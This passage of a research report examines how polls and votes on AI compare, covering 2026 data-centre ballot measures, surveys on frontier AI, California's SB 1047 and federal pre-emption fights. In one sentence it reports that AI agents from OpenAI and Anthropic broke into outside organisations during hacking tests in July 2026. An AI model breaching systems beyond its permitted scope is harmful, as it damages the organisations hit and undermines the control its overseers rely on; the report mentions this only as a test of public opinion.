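| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Rejected a tougher review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Some news reports made the results sound more drastic than they were. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) fits only a minority of the measures. Nine of the measures were advisory, including all those in Illinois. Many of the binding limits apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, and state law may protect projects that already have approval, as The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains.

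Ballotpedia's wider count for 2026 adds six measures from earlier in the year, all of which went against data centres. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided by 13 November went against them. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) uses its own inclusion rule and counts 45 measures on 3 November alone, but Harwood is the exception in that count too.

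Four more measures were due in December, two of them in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents had gathered signatures to challenge the city's financing of a data centre. On 1 December voters upheld the financing, allowing the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That changes the count to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day halt to new data centres, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a ban above 25 megawatts.

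The results resemble the year's polls. In May Gallup reported that a majority of Americans were concerned about data-centre construction in their area, The National Law Review notes. In August Heatmap, a news site covering energy and climate, found that 75% opposed data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic. In September Quinnipiac University found that 72% of voters would oppose a new one, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Across the November measures, 77% of voters sided against data centres, Mother Jones reports. The polls were national and the votes were held in a few dozen communities, so the similarity of 75% and 77% is partly luck. But unlike the polled majorities for background checks, the large majorities against data centres did not shrink when people voted.

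### Why polls and votes agreed on data centres

A vote to restrict data centres often kept the town as residents knew it. Most of the binding results did change the law, with voters adopting 25 new limits and refusing permission or terms for development in only six cases. If status quo bias meant loyalty to existing law, it should have hurt most of the successful measures. But residents probably think of the status quo as the town they live in, and a ban keeps its fields undeveloped. The two places that went the other way, Harwood and Clarksville, fit this reading because builders were already at work on a data centre in each, though two small towns are not much evidence.

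The drawbacks were also local and easy to picture. People worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and they didn't need to understand AI to form a view. They could have the same data centre in mind when a pollster called and when they voted, which makes it harder for a campaign to change what the question seems to be about. The issue also didn't divide the parties as guns do. In Wisconsin, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*.

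The communities that voted were not typical. Mother Jones reports that more than half of the November measures came from citizens' petitions, so opponents in those places had already organised. In Coweta County, Georgia, residents gathered 11,065 valid signatures, just above the 10,971 they needed, to force a vote in January 2027. Towns where nobody objected to a data centre had nothing to vote on. We therefore cannot infer from the 40 results in 41 how a randomly chosen American town would vote, though the national polls suggest that many would vote the same way.

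*‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a vote in Harwood, a town of about 900, on a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. Michael Swartz, a software developer, and his neighbours drafted the measure after learning of a data centre about three weeks before construction began. They collected 91 signatures in three days. Despite this organised opposition, 325 of the 430 people who voted rejected the measure.

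The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and a councilman warned that the developer might try to take its site out of the city, along with the tax revenue. According to The Straits Times, Swartz complained that with the town's ballot wording, "even I would've voted no". Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the existing project, and that the mayor denied the result was a referendum on data centres. Clarksville's vote was also indirect, because it was about how to finance a project, not whether to build it.

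### From local buildings to AI models

The November results are weak evidence of what voters want from rules for AI models, because nobody voted on how companies should test a model, when they may release it or who is liable for the harm it does. The results are not a clear verdict on AI either, because data centres also do other work. Most of their current load comes from cloud computing, though AI drives most new construction, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026).

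Voters who kept a data centre out of their town could still use ChatGPT and other AI services, which run in data centres elsewhere. A strict rule on frontier models, however, might delay or remove services that people use, and its benefits would mostly be accidents that never happen. People may also welcome a local data centre for its taxes even though they fear those accidents, or oppose it because of the noise even though they like AI.

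Supporters of these measures draw such distinctions themselves. CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* reports that Kristin Wade, who collected signatures in the county, said she thinks data centres are necessary and would rather see them on industrial land than ban them. But the measure on the ballot, which she supports, would ban them throughout the county.

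The industry also seems to have taken the results as a complaint about data centres. Soon after the election, a group representing data-centre developers published a pledge to communities. None of its seven commitments concerned AI models. The group's members made promises including to cover their own power costs, use less water and create local jobs.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why a poll and a vote might differ. Each calls for a different test.

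| Explanation | How it would create a gap | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | People who answer polls but don't vote hold different views | Check respondents against public records of who voted |
| Wording | Ballot text is harder to follow or stresses change | Show random halves of one sample the poll question and the ballot text |
| Campaigns | Opponents raise doubts that people had not considered | Ask the same people the same question before and after; vary the arguments at random |
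| Spending | The richer side reaches more voters | Vary advertising at random between similar areas |
| Responsibility | People grow cautious when their answer changes the law | Decide by lottery, before people vote, whether a vote will bind |

Turnout could explain at most 14 of the 36 points in Nevada's gap, and realistically far fewer. About half of the state's adults voted in 2016, so if 86% of all adults supported background checks, including every non-voter, support among voters would still have been 72%. Morris adds that adults as a whole lean slightly to the left of voters, which might explain why liberal measures underperform but not why conservative ones do.

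The evidence on wording is better because Robinson and his co-authors ran experiments and Mellman tested different drafts. Campaigns clearly matter as well. *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions* (Jarvis, 2013) used Californian polls from 1997 to 2010 to check the common belief that support for ballot propositions falls as the vote approaches, and found it surprisingly accurate. But a complicated text gives opponents more to attack, so wording and campaigns may reinforce each other, and their separate effects may not add up to the whole gap.

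The effect of spending is hard to study because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. The supporters of background checks had more money than their opponents but did much worse than the polls suggested. A group campaigning against data centres claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the companies lost almost everywhere. Both cases suggest that money cannot easily overcome strong doubts, although neither shows what would have happened with equal spending.

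The responsibility explanation has the least direct evidence. Robinson suggested that people become less certain of their answer when the change depends on them and not on lawmakers. The data-centre votes offer a rough comparison. All nine advisory votes and 31 of the 32 binding ones went against data centres, so legal force apparently made little difference. But the advisory and binding votes took place in different towns and asked different questions. A state could run a better test by putting the same question to many towns and choosing at random, well before polling day, where the result would bind the council.

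## What do polls about frontier AI measure?

The public has not voted on rules for AI models, so almost all the evidence of what people want from such rules comes from polls. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that the government should do more to control it. It is harder to know what they have in mind, or what they would give up to slow AI down.

### American results from 2026

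On 24–28 September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly selected panel. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

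According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. They wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

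Someone could consistently want both caution and a lead over China, for instance if they hope the two countries slow down together. But when pollsters make people choose, most choose caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) also suggests that the wish to beat China is fairly weak: 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and a third were not sure which country was ahead.

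Americans' concern about AI has risen sharply only once in recent years. Since 2021 Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, and in June 2026 it was 52% again. AI models improved enormously over those three years, but Americans as a whole were no more worried at the end of them, at least by this measure.

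### Results from other countries

In December 2025 researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people in all seven countries tended to agree that "AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India. Few people object to regulation in general, so agreement with this statement is weak evidence of what they would choose if they had to give something up to get regulation.

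The same survey included an experiment that deals with this better. Lundgren and Tallberg gave people a short text on the benefits and risks of AI, then showed them pairs of invented proposals for regulating it at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

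Safety made the most difference. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. Some pairs contained two proposals with the same aim, which pulls both figures towards 50%. If the researchers assigned each feature independently at random, half the pairs were like that, and people chose safety in about 62% of the others. That preference is clear but much weaker than in the Fox News poll, where people had only one thing to weigh and 8 in 10 chose caution.

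The preference for safety was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, while people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation. Chinese respondents wanted national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. The samples came from online panels, which probably represent India or South Africa less well than they represent Germany.

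People can want regulation and still like AI. A column in a Saudi newspaper, Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب* (2026), cites a survey in which 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services brought more benefits than harms, compared with 50% in Japan and 38% in the United States. The column does not name the survey, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, support for regulation is high both in the country most enthusiastic about AI and in one of the least enthusiastic.

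### Do people have the opinions they report?

Many people will give a pollster an opinion on an issue they know nothing about. George Bishop and colleagues showed this in 1980 by asking residents of Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third took a position on repealing it. Political scientists call an answer a nonattitude when the person had no settled opinion before being asked.

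In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse found signs of the same thing on real issues. He studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, more should have switched over four years than over two. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same pattern, because a person with a steady opinion may understand the question differently each time.

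John Zaller offered a third account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People hear arguments and news stories, accept those that don't clash with what they already believe, and end up with a jumble of considerations that may conflict. When a pollster asks them a question, they build an answer on the spot from whichever considerations come to mind. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a paper on what people do when they answer polls, compares this to an arcade claw reaching into a heap of mixed prizes.

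Suppose that six of the ten things a woman has heard about AI make her want to slow it down, and she answers from whichever one she thinks of first. She'll say "too fast" 60% of the time. If a pollster asks her twice, the chance that she gives the same answer both times is only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so her answers will look almost random. But in a poll of a thousand people like her, about 600 will say "too fast", which correctly shows which way they lean. On Zaller's account, unstable answers can still add up to a meaningful result, but that result also depends on what the news, or an earlier question, has made people think about.

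Views on AI do seem mixed in this way. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", which means many people chose more than one.

One test for nonattitudes is to offer respondents a "Not sure" option. Pew did this in February 2026 when it asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 16% chose "Not sure" and 63% said "too quickly". The 63% is almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone gave an opinion. Fewer people gave the other answers in Pew's survey, where 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's. The surveys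 were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a view don't inflate the "too fast" figure much.

Asking the same people twice is a stricter test of whether they have real opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, in February–March and June–July, and 1,241 people took part in both. The correlation between their two answers about AI's likely effect on the United States over ten years was 0.64. In Converse's model, where some people never change their answer and the others answer at random, that correlation would mean that about 64% had real opinions.

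That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Moving from "somewhat negative" to "very negative" lowers the correlation, although it is hardly a change of mind. But the calculation includes only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, probably because the rest said they were unsure at least once, and those people are the most likely to have no settled view. Opinions on AI's overall effect were about as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact. The correlation for reported use was barely higher, at 0.66, although some people's use must really have changed in four months.

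People are much less sure about details. In the Annenberg surveys, 10% of respondents were unsure how AI would affect medical research and 30% were unsure how it would affect American competition with China, though both questions had the same answer options. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 33% were unsure. Such uncertainty predates ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2018 survey in which half of Americans did not know who should decide how AI systems are designed and used, or refused to answer. Nonattitudes seem to be a bigger problem for polls about who should control AI, and how, than for polls about whether it needs control.

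### How much the wording changes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it, depending on the wording. It told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. In April Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 people a more neutral question. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

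The gap of seven to ten points may have little to do with the wording. One of YouGov's versions also mentioned the case against a pause, and support was still 60%. The two organisations also used different online samples, which can affect the results more than the wording does. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked its own sample almost the same question and estimated support at 70%. Comparing different pollsters' results therefore can't isolate the effect of wording.

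Answers to broad questions about whether AI is good or bad vary much more. Monmouth found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth's question described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and it offered fewer answer options. A legislator who saw only one of these polls could conclude either that Americans dread AI or that they mostly welcome it.

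Answer options can also create an opinion or hide one. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC also let people choose neither party or both, and 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, 39% neither, and nearly 2 in 10 both equally. Neither poll shows a clear advantage for either party, but the Fox News result makes it look as though almost everybody has a preference.

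### What people take "AI" to mean

Most polls ask about "AI" and leave people to decide what that covers. Quinnipiac University (2026) defines AI for respondents as technology that does things humans usually do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. In March 2026, 53% of adults still said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI, compared with 51% a year earlier.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (2026) examines what people have in mind when they answer a poll question about AI. In October 2025, researchers asked 500 American adults a question from the polling firm Ipsos, whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what respondents had been thinking about. Most had in mind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, while others thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or something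 futuristic.

A bigger difference was whether people thought about themselves or about society. Only 36% mentioned any effect on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the power of large companies.

| What people considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
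| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

If considering society lowers people's opinion of AI, a poll result could change by several points without anybody learning anything new. Suppose news about layoffs raised the share of people who consider society from 36% to 60%. Agreement would fall from 50% to about 43% (0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 31), and disagreement would rise from 20% to about 27%. Asking about jobs earlier in the poll might have the same effect.

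The study cannot show that this happens, though. People explained their answers after giving them, and those who already disliked AI may have cited social reasons to justify their view. The repeat's results also didn't closely match the original's. Ipsos had found Americans almost evenly divided, with 42% seeing more benefits and 41% more drawbacks, while disagreement was only half as common in the new sample. The evidence that people have different things in mind is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap between them.

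The finding that 8 in 10 want AI kept under human control is similarly vague. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the killer robots in "Terminator", but his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Other people may be thinking of banks and courts. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than 1 in 10 Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, hiring or parole without human supervision. Requiring a bank employee to approve each loan would satisfy some of the 8 in 10 but do nothing about a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

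### Worry without priority

Many people believe that AI could be disastrous but do not treat it as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

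These figures imply that roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two issues (about 2 of the 27 percentage points), compared with about 5% of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

"Don't care" in the title may be too harsh, because voters could name only two issues and some may expect the disaster to be far off. In 2023 YouGov asked about extinction without giving a date, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities set time limits and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. It also estimated that 72% worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Voters may also see nobody to vote for on the issue, since many trust neither party with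 it.

Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. His example is abortion. Polls showed that ending the national right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once it happened. The Argument's poll gives his view some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as already the two most exposed to AI.

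In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in tests. These events were a partial test of whether such incidents change public opinion. There is no sign of a jump in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. It was 63% in Pew's February survey, 71% in a May survey by The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's survey at the end of September. Differences between pollsters could hide a modest change in either direction.

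What powerful people said did change. By the time of the AP-NORC poll, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, while President Trump argued against one because of China. In Zaller's account, such people's arguments supply the considerations that later come to voters' minds, so an effect could take months to appear.

Importance is harder to track than direction, because The Argument's poll came before the incidents and the November exit polls asked about something else. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. When voters chose their top issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). These questions set very different standards, since a person can call several things a major factor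 but can choose only one top issue.

### Sponsors and survey designers

A sponsor can influence a poll's result by choosing what to ask, even without loaded wording. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 69% expected a negative effect on privacy. If an AI company paid for the first question and a campaign group paid for the second, both could report their results honestly and still give readers opposite impressions of public opinion about AI.

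Groups with a position on AI pay for some of the polls that journalists and legislators quote. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* describes a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution in deploying AI. It found that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. People can agree that this "could" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Polls for opposing sponsors on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, found majorities or pluralities on opposite sides.

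However, a sponsor's poll does not always give the most extreme result. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, whereas Rethink Priorities had estimated 70% support for a similar idea three months earlier. The institute's survey also found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, which is in line with what news organisations have found since. Sponsorship alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a poll's answers, though it is a good reason to read the questionnaire.

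Academic surveys have their own problems. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. The median sample was 607 people. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used "representative" inconsistently. Eleven had no author from the countries they studied, and only six had an author from the Global South. In 38, the researchers got no feedback from participants while designing the survey.

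Tahaei and colleagues argue that such surveys carry Western assumptions about ethics into places where people may see the issues differently, and that companies and governments can use them to claim public involvement while making every decision themselves. Their criticism of sampling applies less to Pew or AP-NORC, which recruit at random and publish their methods. The lack of feedback is a more general weakness. Researchers could have first asked a few dozen people what "human control" meant to them, then split it into separate questions about runaway models, automated decisions and jobs.

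### Are findings that keep recurring real opinions?

The best defence of AI polling is that caution keeps winning. It has done so for years, with different questions, samples and sponsors.

| Date | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | 82% said AI or robots needed careful management |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it |
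| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up |
| December 2025 | Fox News | 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose speed |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly |
| May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | 71% said AI was developing too fast |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly |

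Random answers would split fairly evenly between the two sides, so they could not produce this pattern. Ignorance of AI does not explain it either. In the Annenberg survey of June–July 2026, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 63% of those who used AI many times a month or almost every day. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed. The general wish for caution is therefore a real opinion.

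But polls with the same flaw can all be wrong in the same way. Of the questions in the table, only Fox News's asked people to accept a possible loss, that of falling behind China. None asked whether people would wait a year for a better chatbot or a new medical tool, or pay more for one. Large majorities in polls also favoured background checks for gun buyers, but much of that support disappeared when people voted.

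People also can't have had the same technology in mind throughout, since those who wanted careful management in 2018 had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The attitude that has lasted is closer to a disposition, a wariness of powerful technology controlled by companies that people don't trust. Like the public mood that Stimson and his colleagues tracked, this wariness can show legislators which direction people want policy to move in, but not which bill to pass.

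A legislator who votes for stricter rules on frontier AI can therefore be fairly confident that most Americans want them. But she cannot infer that a majority supports any particular licence, liability rule or pause, because a third of people don't know which level of government should be in charge. To find out, she would need a poll on the bill itself that also explained what it might delay or make more expensive. Even if a majority supported the bill, probably very few people would change their vote over it, if The Argument's figures still hold.

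## What have polls and elections done to AI law so far?

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, and strict rules should have followed if polls simply determined policy. Since 2024, American officials have made several major decisions about AI law with poll results available to them, but it is much harder to find a decision that the polls changed than to find out who cited them.

### California's SB 1047 and its rival polls

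In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have made companies that spend more than $100 million training an AI model write and follow a safety plan, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over disasters that a company should have prevented. Pollsters asked Californians about it at least six times between May and September, and support ranged from 28% to 77%. The highest figure came from a poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, according to The American Prospect.

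Three of the six polls were published in enough detail to compare. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) came from the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution on AI. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted in August. In September the institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher critical of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

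| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What respondents read about the bill | It requires safety tests and makes developers liable for catastrophes if they took too few precautions | It creates a state agency and could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines | It requires safety protocols and audits, creates a state board and lets the attorney general sue |
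| Arguments in favour | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Red tape would drive companies away and hurt small developers | Companies would leave and take jobs with them | It could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

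Another problem with the Chamber's poll is that, just before the question on SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. This gave them a reason to dislike a bill that might drive those jobs away.

The Chamber gave its result to Politico's California newsletter shortly before the Assembly voted, but did not at first publish the full question. When The American Prospect obtained the wording, Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A push poll is a sales pitch disguised as a survey. The Chamber replied that the language came from the bill. The question's description of small startups was misleading, since hardly any startup spends $100 million on training one model. But its mention of a new state agency had a basis in the bill, which still contained a Frontier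 Model Division when the interviews ended on 12 August. Wiener removed the division three days later.

AIPI's July question gave both sides' arguments but described only the bill's more attractive parts. The September poll is the best of the three because a critic helped to write it. Support was still well above opposition, but many respondents probably first heard of SB 1047 from the question. In July, 59% supported the bill when they first read about it, but only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were unsure.

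### Industry advice and a veto

In early August, AIPI's press release *Poll* reported that 65% of Californian voters supported the bill as it stood, and argued against changes that Anthropic had proposed. On 15 August Wiener nonetheless amended the bill substantially in response to letters from companies. Bustamante recounts that he dropped a penalty for perjury as well as the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

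The polls can't explain much of the bill's success in the legislature either. The state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, before AIPI had polled anyone about it. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and so might give the public false confidence. He also thought it should distinguish between risky and ordinary uses, and that regulation needed better evidence about where the technology was heading. The message does not mention a poll. Newsom seems to have acted as a trustee who shared the public's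 aim but rejected the bill as the means.

Newsom had other reasons to hesitate, though nobody outside his office can say how much each one counted. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly hired a lobbyist close to him. He could not run for governor again, but a possible presidential campaign gave him other voters and donors to consider.

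When AIPI had asked about the bill in July, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a state legislator who supported it, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. People overstate such effects when a pollster has just spent several minutes asking them about one subject. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues.

The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Senator Scott Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions, according to his office. Newsom convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on their report. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The experts' influence on it is easier to trace than any poll's,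 because the text follows several of their recommendations.

### The moratorium and the fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Before the vote, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed the ban, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and published the poll to influence the debate. One question told people that the ban could weaken protections for children, so the 70% opposition on that question is less informative than the 59%.

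The 99 to 1 tally against the ban exaggerates how much senators deferred to the public, because the vote came much closer to failing than that margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she then withdrew her support. Without her the ban lacked the votes to survive, and Cruz himself joined the majority against it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also written to Congress to oppose the ban, so senators did not need a poll to know that Republicans at home objected. The poll may have reassured some of them, but the governors' opposition and Blackburn's reversal are enough to explain the result.

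The wider question is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Both sides can cite polls. In Rosenblatt's survey, 51% of likely Californian voters thought the federal government was the best place to make AI policy and 25% thought the states were. A month later Ball and AIPI asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47% wanted California to lead while 34% wanted to leave AI to the federal government alone. When Common Sense Media offered both levels of government as an option, 73% chose it. These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a national law and still not want Congress to cancel California's while no national law exists.

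Supporters of pre-emption kept trying, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Pre-emption was still a central dispute between the political groups that spent money on AI in the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

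States continued to legislate in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, also requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on bringing the text closer to California's. Polls showed a general wish for regulation, which either version could satisfy, so they gave her no basis for choosing between them. Alex Bores, the law's author in the Assembly, then ran for Congress. Opponents of regulation in the AI industry and supporters of regulation both spent money on his primary, which drew more AI money than any other race that year.

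### Why federal policy has not followed the majority

In autumn 2026 President Trump refused to slow AI development, although most Americans thought it was going too fast. There are four possible explanations, some stronger than others.

Defying this majority looked safe because so few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Most people who wanted a slowdown were unlikely to change their vote over the issue. Trump also could not run again, though Republicans in Congress could still lose their seats.

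Party loyalty weakened that threat further. In CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican member of Congress who sided with the president against these voters on AI could expect to keep nearly all of their votes.

Lobbying matters more for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal law slowing AI would need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An opponent has to succeed at only one of these stages. This helps explain why public opinion seemed so much more powerful in July 2025, when the majority only had to prevent a new federal ban on state laws. In California in 2024 and Washington in 2026, the majority wanted a new law or policy, and one person's refusal was enough to stop it.

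The idea of a race with China gave officials a reason to refuse AI regulation, and many of them probably believed it sincerely. Voters found it less convincing. In a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions that would keep any country from building a very powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible. After the 2026 elections, Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said "beat China" had not resonated where her party needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But in the CBS poll of September, most Americans agreed that their country must develop AI faster than China. The argument probably reassured loyal Republicans, even if it won over few others.

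### Money from AI groups in the 2026 elections

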